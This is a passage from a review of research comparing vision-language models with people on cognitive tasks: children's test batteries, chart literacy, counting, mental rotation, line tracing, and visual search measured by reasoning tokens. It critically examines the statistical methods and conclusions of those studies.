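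Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes. This is weaker evidence, because the models scored close to chance on the whole test. In theory of mind, children found some kinds of question harder than others, but models did about equally well on all of them. The two groups had roughly the same pattern of difficulty only in sentence understanding.

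### Comparing wrong answers

The third scale uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If d is the share of children who chose an option and m is the share of a model's runs that produced it, the divergence is the sum of d × ln(d / m) over all the options. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

Take an invented item with four options:

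| Observer | Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Third wrong answer | Divergence from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Model A | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Even guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.22 |

Model A is exactly as accurate as the children, but its most common wrong answer is different from theirs, so its answers are as far from the children's as guesses would be. Model B is less accurate, but its answers are much closer to the children's because it has the same most common wrong answer.

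Tan and colleagues grouped the children into ability bands one unit of θ wide and calculated the divergence for each band. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models best matched the more able children, and the smallest models best matched the less able ones, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model and, with a few exceptions, varied little with the children's ability. In mental rotation, divergence was fairly low for every model in every band.

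### Is a small model like a young child?

Guessing alone could produce much of the match between small models and young children, so the match may not show that small models resemble young children and become more like older ones as they grow. If the less able children split their answers 30%, 28%, 22% and 20% across the four options, a model that guesses evenly would have a divergence of only 0.01 from them, compared with 0.22 from the children in the table. A model that understood nothing would therefore look like a child of low ability. The mental rotation results fit this explanation, since divergence was low on that test and the models scored at chance.

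The calculation also favours models with scattered answers. If a model never chose an option in its ten or so runs, its share for that option is zero, which would make the divergence infinite. Tan and colleagues avoided this by adding one part in a trillion to every share. But if 10% of children chose an option that the model never did, that option alone adds about 2.5 to the divergence, more than ten times the difference between Models A and B. Less able children choose every option fairly often, so comparison with them penalises a large model that keeps giving the same answer much more heavily than a small, erratic one.

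Shuffling the options can make a habit of picking one label look like guessing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a US census survey to 43 text-only models. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A", especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers averaged over all the orders, the answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so the models seemed to resemble whichever groups of people had the most evenly spread answers. A small VLM that always picked "A" would likewise look much like a guessing child in LEVANTE-bench, even though the model wasn't guessing.

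A small model's score also depends on the prompt. In trials before the main experiment, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored between 28% and 57% in mathematics with different prompts, so the choice of prompt may change which children it appears to match.

*DevBench*, an earlier study by Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), gives somewhat better evidence for a developmental pattern. Its vocabulary test had data from 1,780 people, from three-year-olds to adults. Less accurate models were more like younger children than older ones, and one model, OpenCLIP, went from matching younger children to matching older ones during training. The study adjusted how strongly each model favoured its top choice to best fit people's responses, so a general difference in confidence is less likely to explain the pattern than in LEVANTE-bench.

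But in the same test, more accurate models were closer to people of every age, including the youngest. A weak model resembled a young child more than an adult, but a strong model resembled the young child even more. CVCL, a model trained on video from a camera worn by one young child, was no closer to people on vocabulary than an untrained network (both had a divergence of 0.740). CLIP-large, trained on web images, had a divergence of 0.179. CVCL learned from only 600,000 images, so it may not have learned the words.

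The case would be more convincing if small models chose children's most common wrong answers more often than an artificial guesser with the same accuracy, and if they did worst on the items that young children find hardest. The small item-level correlations in LEVANTE-bench give little sign of shared difficulty, although they use a single difficulty value per item for children of all ages.

### Chart-reading tests

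Charts are a useful test for adults because reading them combines vision, language and arithmetic, and even educated people often misread them. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) combined six tests into CHART-6, a suite of 851 questions, and gave it to eight models. GPT-4V generally did best.

For each question, the researchers calculated the share of people who answered correctly and the share of a model's ten runs that did. The correlation between the two shares across questions shows whether the same questions were hard for people and the model, but it doesn't account for which wrong answers they gave.

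| Test | Questions | Content | GPT-4V's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | Basic graph literacy | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 53 | Twelve types of chart | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 60 | Mostly misleading charts | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 384 | Bar charts of real data | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | Bar, line and scatter plots | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA-Human | 125 | Charts from the web | 0.34 | 0.89 |

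These figures count answers in an unusable format as wrong, and no model consistently followed the required format. When Verma and colleagues excluded those answers, the model closest to people changed on three of the tests, but the highest correlation on any test was still only 0.63.

The ceilings are much higher than the one for silhouettes, which was an average over pairs of individuals. For CHART-6, the researchers randomly split people into two halves, correlated the halves' accuracies across questions, and corrected for each half being smaller than the full group. With hundreds of people, individual differences average out and the ceiling approaches 1.

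No individual would reach that ceiling. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints people's accuracy on each VLAT question, which averages about 64% and ranges from 15% to 100%. One person's correlation with the group should be roughly the standard deviation of those accuracies (0.26) divided by that of a single right-or-wrong answer (0.48), or a little over 0.5. The confidence interval for GPT-4V's correlation on this test runs from 0.19 to 0.57, which includes that value. GPT-4V clearly differed from the average person, but it may have been no further from the average on this test than many individuals are.

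### Newer models on charts

The models tested in CHART-6 are now old. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 solve many complex chart problems, but say nobody has established whether they do so the way people do. Later studies mostly report accuracy, which has risen sharply. Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, retested 107 CHART-6 questions that GPT-4V had failed. GPT-5 correctly answered over 80% of those from GGR and nearly 80% of those from VLAT, but still struggled with CALVI and HOLF. On the one GGR question it failed every time, GPT-5 answered 24, which was closer to the actual height of the bars than the official answer of 25.

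In Lee, Kim and colleagues' *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026), eight of 15 models beat the human average of 65.5% on VLAT, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99.7%. Gemini made too few errors to show a pattern that could be compared with people's, so that comparison would need harder charts. Accuracy also depended on the procedure. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% when it answered directly and 93.9% when it first had to describe the chart and explain its reasoning.

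Seto and colleagues come closest to an item-by-item comparison. They wrote new charts and questions on the pattern of VLAT and set the models' results beside people's results on the original test. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each did better than people on 47 of the 53 questions. The exceptions include some that people find easy:

| Task | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
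|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an extreme value in a stacked area chart | 97% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Read a value from a scatterplot | 85% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Compare regions on a shaded map | 92% | 96% | 1% | 100% |
| Compare absolute values in a stacked area chart | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last task had only two possible answers, but people scored 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some may have skipped the question, but many probably read the height of a band's upper edge as its value, when the value is the band's thickness. The models did not make this mistake.

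The models' very low scores are harder to interpret. The scoring program marked some of Claude's correct answers wrong because they discussed every option. When two strong models both score zero, the cause may also be a flaw in the new question or its answer key.

In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classified 309 wrong answers from four models, adapting a scheme developed from people's mistakes. Models, like people, sometimes misunderstood the task or misread colours and values. Duan and colleagues had to add categories for faulty inferences, self-contradiction and answers that changed with the order of the options, and they call these errors machine-specific. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 put South Korea's internet speed at about 14.5 and then listed two countries with speeds of 16.8 as slower.

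The label "machine-specific" is premature because the study collected no new human answers under the same conditions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that option order affects people's survey answers too. The classification also relies on the models' own explanations, which may not describe how they reached their answers.

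## Geometry, counting and mental rotation: does human response time predict model error?

Accuracy scores leave out how long people took to answer. People need longer to count seven scattered cups than three, but a correct count gets full marks either way. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, used this extra time to predict where VLMs fail. They hypothesize that people handle harder images by working through the parts one after another, which takes longer but helps them stay accurate, and that VLMs cannot do this with images, although they can work serially in text because they generate one token at a time. If so, VLMs should fail most on the images that slow people down.

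Budny and colleagues tested this hypothesis on geometry, counting and mental rotation, comparing people recruited online with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL. Newer models have replaced all four, so their accuracies are out of date. The logic of the test still matters because researchers still cite the hypothesis to explain VLM errors.

### Finding the odd shape out

In the geometry task, each image showed six drawings. Five followed the same geometric concept, such as a tangent or a right angle, and the other had the same parts but broke two of the relations between them. The task covered 37 concepts, each defined by one to four basic elements. People had to click on the odd one out as quickly as they could.

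Models did worst on the concepts that took people longest (r = −0.73), but they also did worst on the concepts that people most often got wrong (r = 0.75). The second correlation fits poorly with the hypothesis that people slow down on complex drawings but stay accurate. People's accuracy was 78.2% overall and 58.0% on a set of trials from five of the more complex concepts, while the models' accuracy fell from 66.9% to 45.5%. The gap between people and models was only slightly wider on the harder set (12.5 points) than overall (11.3 points).

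People may simply be slower on the drawings they find harder, for whatever reason. To check whether time predicts model accuracy beyond this, one can calculate a partial correlation, which holds human accuracy constant. If t is human time, h human accuracy and m model accuracy, it is

r(t, m given h) = [r(t, m) − r(t, h) × r(h, m)] / √[(1 − r(t, h)²) × (1 − r(h, m)²)].

The geometry result could be strong evidence that human response time predicts model accuracy independently of human accuracy, or almost none. Budny and colleagues do not report the correlation between human time and human accuracy, which is needed to tell. If that correlation were −0.5, the partial correlation between human time and model accuracy, controlling for human accuracy, would be −0.62. If it were −0.9, the partial correlation would be only −0.19.

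### Counting overlapping shapes

The counting task was better designed because Budny and colleagues could change the colours while keeping the number of shapes and their overlap the same. Each image contained one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapped by 60% to 80%, and they were either all one colour or all different colours.

| Shapes | People | Four models | Three reasoning models |
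|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Separate, distinct colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| Overlapping, one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Overlapping, distinct colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 72.1% |

Giving overlapping shapes distinct colours raised the four models' accuracy by 17.8 points. People gained 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and did not become significantly faster. Budny and colleagues had predicted this difference. If a model can only tell objects apart by naming them, names like "the red one" and "the green one" help it keep track of what it has counted. People don't need these names because they can attend to each shape at its location.

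This is the most diagnostic result in the study because a general difference in difficulty does not explain it. If colours just made the pictures easier, people should have benefited too, and at 70% they had plenty of room to improve. But colours might help a model without any naming, by making the edges between shapes easier for the encoder to detect.

If naming is the cause, colours should help more when a model writes more. The evidence for this is weak. The benefit was 17.8 points with a plain instruction, 19.8 when the same models had to count the objects one at a time in writing, and 28.2 for the reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4). But the reasoning models differed from the first four in more than how much they wrote. The plain instruction also did not forbid writing, so some models may have listed the colours anyway. A cleaner test would use eight shades of blue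 that are easy to tell apart but hard to name.

Overlap lowered people's accuracy by almost 30 points in the paper's table, although the text describes their accuracy as sustained across the four conditions. With distinct colours, accuracy fell by 26.7 points for people and 29.6 for the four models. People also took longer on overlapping shapes, but the extra time did not fully preserve their accuracy.

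People coped much better than the models with larger numbers of shapes. With eight overlapping shapes of one colour, people were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as their accuracy across all numbers of shapes. The four models' accuracy fell to 9.5%, and using distinct colours raised it only to 14.5%. This contrast supports the hypothesis better than the reported correlation of −0.97 between human response time and model accuracy. Response time rises and model accuracy falls as shapes are added, and any two quantities that change steadily with the number of shapes will be strongly correlated.

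### Rotated letters

In the third task, people and models saw two letter-like shapes and judged whether they were the same shape at different angles or mirror images. Psychologists have used such tasks since 1971, when Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that response time rose linearly with the angle between two objects. The usual explanation is that people rotate one object in their minds until it lines up with the other, and a larger rotation takes longer.

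People's response times in the new study also rose with the angle, while model accuracy fell (r = −0.88). This correlation covers only angles up to 90° and rests on ten data points. At larger angles, model accuracy had little room to fall further. The models averaged 56.7% over all angles, and guessing would give 50%. On a harder set with angles from 90° to 270°, they scored 47.8%, while people scored 75.2%, not far below their overall 79.6%. People come closest to the hypothesized pattern here, slowing down a lot but losing little accuracy.

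A model that compared the two pictures without rotating either would also do well at small angles and guess at large ones, so this pattern does not show that the models tried to rotate the letters and failed. Model accuracy also does not always fall as the angle increases. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), models had to take the viewpoint of a figure turned to different angles. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on one type of question rose from 40% at small angles to 75% near 180°, and GPT-4o and o4-mini did worst at intermediate angles.

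Even a network that rotates in steps may not make the same errors as people. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a network built to rotate in steps. It used an average of 0.71 steps at 60° and 1.03 at both 120° and 180°. If each step takes a fixed time, this reproduces the rise in people's response times up to 120° but not beyond. The network showed no error consistency with people, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so there was little shared pattern of errors for it to match.

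Three-dimensional rotation remained hard for leading models in 2026. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a rotation test and Gemini 3.5 Pro scored 40%. This test differs too much from the rotated-letter task to show how much models have improved since 2025.

### What a slow response can mean

The argument from response time assumes that people respond more slowly because they process more items one after another. In a simple serial model, each extra item adds a fixed amount of time, as *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* explains. But parallel processing can also take longer as items are added. *A new perspective on binaural integration using response time methodology*, a paper on hearing, calls it "fallacious on several grounds" to infer serial processing from rising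 response times.

Suppose a person processes all the items at once and answers when the last one is finished. The response time is then the longest of n separate times. If each item takes one second on average, and the times vary independently in the way that waiting times often do (an exponential distribution), the expected total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n seconds.

That is 1 second for one item, 2.08 for four and 2.72 for eight. A serial process would need 8 seconds for eight items. The two curves have different shapes, but model accuracy could correlate strongly with either.

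Response times also vary for images with nothing to count or rotate. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) found that a network's processing time correlated positively with how long people took to name the object in a picture, even among the pictures people named fastest. People's times included finding and clicking the right label, and Budny and colleagues' participants also answered the geometry and rotation questions by clicking.

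A long human response time does not by itself mean that a vision model will fail. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that a vision model (not a VLM) trained on several views of the same scenes matched people's accuracy on judgements of 3D shape, and also predicted their errors and reaction times.

Limiting how long people can look at an image is a more direct test than recording how long they choose to take. If VLMs lack a serial stage, they might fail on the same questions as people who have only had a glimpse. *HumanVQA* showed people images either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they wanted. On average, VLMs with a language model shared more errors with the people who had unlimited time, even after correcting for accuracy. CLIP and similar encoders, which process the image and the text separately,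 were closer to the people who had only a glimpse, though about as close as their accuracy alone predicted. These results don't support the idea that a VLM answers like a person at first glance, but many of the questions may have needed little serial work, and the paper draws no conclusion about shared mechanisms.

### Giving models a way to work serially

Budny and colleagues also gave o3 image tools, such as cropping and rotating, to supply what they thought was missing. They tested it on 400 of the harder trials and describe the results as causal evidence. With the tools, o3 scored 88.8% on rotated letters, compared with 75.2% for people, and counted eight separate shapes perfectly. On eight overlapping shapes, it scored only 10.0% with one colour and 28.0% with distinct colours, no better than the reasoning models without tools. On the geometry task, it scored 66.0%, compared with 58.0%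 for people, but with only 100 trials the difference could be due to chance.

The rotation result shows that models can do the task once something else turns the letters upright. It does not show that the models lacked serial processing, because comparing two upright letters is a different and easier task, and turning them upright would remove any cause of failure that depends on the angle. The result for overlapping shapes is even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because adding serial steps should reduce the errors if a lack of serial processing causes them. Budny and colleagues reply that cropping is the wrong kind of serial step, since it cannot isolate a shape that lies on top of another. That is plausible, but it is equally plausible that the models could not make out the separate shapes.

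A tool also does not ensure that a model solves the problem the way people do. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* gave a model a tool that rotated an object in small steps, and required at least five steps because the model otherwise tended to answer at once. The model scored between 50% and 62.5%. The paper reports no case in which it kept rotating the object until it confirmed a match.

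Written reasoning helps most when a problem breaks down into parts that words can describe. In *From Perception to Integration* (2026), four VLMs answered separate visual questions with 87.2% to 91.4% accuracy without reasoning. On questions that combined several such judgements, reasoning raised their accuracy by an average of 40.8 points. This fits Budny and colleagues' view that the models' serial processing is linguistic.

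In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) let nine newer models count objects one by one, as children do when they learn to count, by placing numbered tags on a picture and looking at the result before answering. On pictures of dots, tagging raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36% to 50%, but four other models did significantly worse with it. GPT-5 mini, which often put its tags in the wrong place, fell from 48% to 18%. On photographs with two to ten objects, only one model reliably improved. Forcing Flash-Lite to place one tag at a time, instead of several at once, did not help. A procedure for counting one by one was not enough for these models, because many of them could not carry out the individual steps precisely.

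Flash-Lite's counting accuracy followed a more human-like pattern when it marked the dots with tags. Children count objects in a regular arrangement more accurately than scattered ones. With tags, Flash-Lite was right on 90.3% of regular arrangements, 79.2% of random ones and 70.8% of clusters. When it answered directly, the order was reversed, at 51.4%, 58.3% and 66.7%. Accuracy on a single task would not show this change.

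Jia and colleagues' results also show how much models' counting has improved since 2025. All nine models did very well with up to four dots, roughly the range in which people subitize. Beyond that, six fell below 80% accuracy before reaching ten dots, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 80% up to about 150. Both can generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, so answering "directly" does not necessarily mean counting at a glance. Photographs remained difficult, and no model gave the right count for more than 52% of those with 8 to 80 objects.

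A model may also represent the right count internally and still give the wrong answer. Jia and colleagues cite evidence for this from *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which distinguishes failures to recognize objects, represent their number and state that number. Only some of these would be failures of serial processing.

### Following one line among others

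According to decades of experiments, people also work serially when they follow a line with their eyes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and four other models on this task. Their main tests used lines that never crossed. In one, a single spiral passed through eight dots of different colours, and the models had to list the colours in order. The researchers varied how tightly the spiral was wound but kept its length and the number of dots the same.

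| Observer | Loose spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

The errors were systematic. When a model failed on the same image in two separate runs, it gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Eight colours can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so chance is very unlikely to explain this. These percentages compare each model only with itself, so they do not show that different models make the same errors, or that models share errors with people, who made almost none. Most models typically went wrong by jumping from one turn of the spiral to the dot beside it on the next turn out. Gemini 3 Flash rarely did this, and most of its errors had no such simple description.

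In some respects this is a stronger case than the 2025 experiments, because people stayed accurate. But it does not test whether human response time predicts model error, because Hong and colleagues report an average time for the tight spirals, 11.3 seconds, but no comparable figure for the loose ones. The number of steps in the serial procedure also stayed the same while the models' accuracy collapsed, so the procedure's length cannot explain the collapse, although each step may have become harder.

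Further experiments suggest that neighbouring lines interfere. Qwen3-VL-8B followed a single straight line through four dots perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 28% when the researchers added a parallel line, with its own dots, on each side, but was 99% when they kept the extra dots and removed the lines joining them. In another set of images, covering a competing dot on a neighbouring line raised accuracy from 76.5% to 90.0%, while covering a random patch of background had no effect. Confusing which dot belongs to which line resembles a binding error as much as a failure to proceed step by step.

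Hong and colleagues also used probes to locate the source of the errors. A probe could always identify a dot's colour from the part of the vision encoder's output that covered it. From the same part, it could identify the colour of the next dot on the line 57.0% of the time when the line was alone and 36.6% when there were two neighbouring lines, compared with about 14% by guessing. The information about the next dot was therefore already weaker before it reached the language model. However, a solver that moved along the line would not need the next dot's colour in advance, so the probe shows what the encoder fails to provide for the whole picture at once and does not show that a serial step fails.

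Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 points, but most of the other models gained little. GPT-5.4 used about seven times as many reasoning tokens on these as on the loose spirals. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) treats the number of reasoning tokens as a counterpart to human response time. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 described following the line from dot to dot on loose spirals, but on tight ones it tended to divide the spiral into rings and work out how they joined. Telling the models to follow the line step by step helped little, even when they had written the instructions themselves and described much the same procedure as a person would.

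## Visual search: does a model's effort grow with the number of distractors?

Budny and colleagues used people's response times to predict which images VLMs would get wrong. A more direct approach is to measure a model's own effort and see whether it rises under the same conditions as people's. Visual search suits this comparison because psychologists have studied it for decades. In a visual search task, an observer looks for a target among distractors, and the researcher varies the total number of items, called the set size.

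### Feature search and conjunction search

People find a red T among black Ts at once, however many black Ts there are. Psychologists call this feature search, because a single feature, colour, sets the target apart. If the distractors are red Ls and black Ts, the search takes longer with each added item. This is called conjunction search, because only the combination of colour and shape identifies the target.

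In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system registers colours, orientations and other features in parallel across the whole scene. Binding these features correctly into objects requires attention, which moves from one location to the next. Under this theory, a viewer can find a red T among black Ts by detecting red anywhere in the scene, but must check items one after another to find it among red Ls and black Ts.

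They tested this on six people, using cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. People looked for a green T in the conjunction condition and for either a blue letter or an S in the feature condition. When the target was present, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search time in the conjunction condition and 3.1 milliseconds in the feature condition.

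When there was no green T, each additional letter lengthened the search by 67.1 milliseconds. The theory predicts that the slope, the extra time per added item, should be twice as steep when the target is absent. Someone who checks n items in random order and stops at the target will check (n + 1)/2 of them on average, but has to check all n to conclude that the target is absent. In this experiment, the slope was 2.3 times as steep.

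### Why the slope matters more than the total time

The total time includes taking in the display, choosing an answer and pressing a key. With only one letter on the card, people took 422 milliseconds to detect the green T, about the same as for the feature targets (426 for the S and 446 for the blue letter). The green T was therefore harder to find among other letters but no harder to recognize.

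In *Visual Search Revived*, Wolfe (2016) gives the example of looking for the name of a capital city among scattered words. Spelling all the words backwards makes each one slower to read, so the slope of search time against the number of words gets steeper. If half the words are red and the reader knows the target is black, the slope halves. Asking whether the city lies east or west of Zurich adds time only once, after the reader has found it, so the slope stays the same.

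People can also search slowly without checking items one by one. Treisman and Gelade's participants took longer on average to find a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones than to find a coloured letter. But the extra time per item shrank as the display grew, instead of staying constant.

Even a constant slope does not rule out parallel processing, and psychologists agree much more about the pattern than about its cause. Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz (2010), in *Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search*, collected about 112,000 human trials and found that the spread of response times did not change with set size in the way the standard one-by-one account predicts. Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, reproduced the same data with a simulation based on eye movements, blurry peripheral vision and task strategies, without any covert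 shifts of attention.

### Reasoning tokens in place of response time

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (June 2026), Wick tested whether VLMs show the same pattern. A single call to a model has no meaningful response time, so Wick counted reasoning tokens instead. Wick gave six model configurations the main displays, which contained 4 to 32 letters, with 25 trials for each combination of conditions, and used 75,910 trials from Wolfe and colleagues' data as the human benchmark.

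The number of tokens stayed flat in feature search, as human response time does. In conjunction search, it rose with the number of letters in the models that deliberated. GPT-5.5 used 4.98 more tokens for each added letter, or about 140 more for 32 letters than for 4. Leading models stayed accurate as the displays grew, while mid-tier models fell to chance. Wick also ran a control and concluded that the letters were not too small or blurred for the models to make out.

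Across 16 averaged cells, token counts and human response times correlated at 0.73. With so few cells, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.90, even if the cells are treated as independent. The human data also came from different displays, so the correlation compares only the general shape of the two sets of results. According to Kieras and Meyer, people searched for a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones, with 3 to 18 items per display.

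### Where the models departed from people

In the human data, response times in conjunction search rose by 25.7 milliseconds per item when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present, a ratio of about 2.8. The models' token counts instead rose faster when the target was present.

A correlation of 0.73 does not rule out such a reversal. Suppose a model's effort does not grow with the number of distractors in feature search, and its conjunction search slopes match people's except that the target-present and target-absent slopes are swapped. Over four set sizes, this model would still correlate with people at about 0.5, because conjunction search is harder than feature search for both.

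Wick also tested the models on three other tasks. In one, they looked for a T among Ls of the same colour, so colour could not guide the search. In another, they counted one to four black Ts among black Ls. The last task used tilted and vertical bars to test for search asymmetry, which occurs when finding A among B is easier than finding B among A. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones easily, but not a vertical bar among tilted ones. According to feature-integration theory, such asymmetries arise because one item has a feature that the other lacks, and a feature's presence is easier to detect than its absence.

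| Task | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature search | Time flat | Tokens flat | Tokens flat |
| Conjunction search | Time rises, faster if target absent | Tokens rise, faster if target present | Tokens flat |
| T among Ls of one colour | Time rises | Tokens rise, fastest if target absent | About four tokens throughout |
| Counting one to four Ts | Undercounting predicted | 99.3% correct | 96.7% correct |
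| Confirming that no tilted bar is among vertical ones | Expected to be easy | 100 of 100 correct, median 241 tokens | 51 of 100 correct |

The reversal does not appear in the third row, where GPT-5.5 looked for a T among Ls. Its token count rose most steeply when there was no T, as people's response times would. The reversal is therefore specific to the conjunction displays.

The counting result is weaker evidence of a difference between the model and people than it appears. Wick predicted that people would undercount, based on research showing that radiologists and others who search for several targets tend to miss some after finding the first. But nobody tested people on these displays, and they might have counted four Ts correctly with unlimited time. GPT-5.5 counted accurately but deliberated at length, using more than a thousand tokens per trial on the most crowded displays.

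The models differed most clearly from people on the bars. Both had most trouble confirming that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one, which should be easy if a tilted bar stands out. GPT-5.5 used a median of 241 tokens for this, compared with 69 to confirm that there was no vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude hardly reasoned in either case, and was right 51 times out of 100 on the vertical bars and 96 on the tilted ones. The questions also differed in one word, "tilted" or "vertical", so the wording may have contributed to the difference.

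### How well reasoning tokens measure effort

The main problem with counting tokens is that a model may do the computation that produces its answer before it writes anything. Claude Opus 4.8, which adjusts how much it reasons, answered most of the detection questions correctly with almost no written reasoning, and its token counts correlated with human response times at only 0.21. This does not mean that its searches were easy. In the test with the bars, the difficulty showed up only in its errors.

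Research on text problems gives the measure some support. MIT News reported in 2025 that the problems requiring the most processing from reasoning models also take people the longest. In that study, by de Varda and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across seven tasks, according to Hu and Wang (2026) in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence when people and models judged invented words. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) also calls the assumed link between reasoning length and problem difficulty misleading.

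Token counts also depend on training and settings. Hu and Wang ran two open models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On arithmetic, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and on all six tasks the correlation with human times stayed about the same. They infer that the setting works as an upper limit, and that models learn in training how many tokens to spend on each kind of problem. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) found that larger VLMs wrote shorter responses to the same questions, and that turning on reasoning roughly doubled smaller models' median response length on easy questions. Comparing slopes within one model, as Wick does, avoids most of these problems.

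It does not rule out that a model writes more simply because there is more to describe. Text studies face a similar problem. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), longer items took people longer (r = 0.67), so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. For Wick's displays, feature search is a partial control, because adding letters there did not add tokens. But in conjunction displays, where many letters share a feature with the target, a model might list those letters without using the list to reach its answer. Wick acknowledges that settling this would require reading the reasoning itself.

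### Measuring errors instead of tokens

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models without reasoning and counting their errors. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which quarter of an image contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. When colour set the target apart, its accuracy was 85% regardless of the number of distractors. When the target differed only in shape, or in a combination of shape and colour, accuracy fell as distractors were added. Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed a much smaller difference between colour and shape, so not every model showed the human-like pattern.

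Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, made a closer comparison by testing 1,250 people and three small Google models on the same images. The task was to decide whether a display of 4 to 256 items contained a solid yellow square or, in 3D scenes, a cube. Across 18 conditions, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's error rates and at 0.91 with people's response times. Both correlations are higher than Wick's and are based on far better human data.

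But each error rate was an average over displays with and without the target, so a model that always answers "present" would get half of them wrong, the same as a model that guesses. When the target was absent, people made fewer errors and, in all but the easiest searches, took longer. The models often defaulted to one answer. In one conjunction condition, they missed at most 9% of the targets but, in the largest displays, reported a target in more than half of the images that had none. In the hardest 3D condition, they missed up to 79% of the targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there.

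Zhang and colleagues see a similar reversal in Wick's results and suggest that it generalizes across kinds of models, but the two reversals are only loosely similar. Zhang's models had to output a single digit, so they could not spend longer on a hard display, and their bias changed direction between conditions. Wick's reversal was in how much the models wrote, on tasks where the leading models were mostly accurate.

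Their experiment also included a version of Wolfe's red and black words. In one condition, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. In another, blue circles replaced some of both, which reduced the number of yellow circles from 64 to 42 in displays of 128 items. An observer who filters by colour can ignore everything blue and so has fewer items left to check. This condition was easier for people but harder for the models, even though the overall order of difficulty across conditions was similar for both.

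### What the reversed slope implies

Wick suggests that a model may look for one target, spend tokens on locating and justifying it, and stop early when it decides to answer "no". Stopping early better explains the reversal, because it makes the slope shallower when the target is absent. Justifying a single target should mostly add a fixed number of tokens, like the question about Zurich, and would make the slope steeper only if the justification grew with the number of letters.

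A person who stopped searching early would miss targets. If GPT-5.5 stops early and stays accurate, its "no" probably relies partly on information from outside the written search, such as the parallel processing of the image before the first token. Claude's correct answers with almost no reasoning show that this is possible for at least some displays. GPT-5.5 may instead check every letter but write less about each one when the target is absent, in which case the number of tokens would be a poor measure of the number of checks.

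On either explanation, the rising slope no longer supports the claim that GPT-5.5 searches as people do. It shows that the model deliberates more over conjunctions than over single features, which would be true of many search procedures. The case for a human-like search depended on comparing the slopes for present and absent targets, because a search that stops when it finds the target, and checks every item when there is none, predicts how the two slopes should differ. GPT-5.5 may still work serially in its written reasoning, and its results with Ts among Ls are compatible with a human-like search. On the conjunction displays, either it stops by a different rule than people do or its token use does not correspond to human search time.

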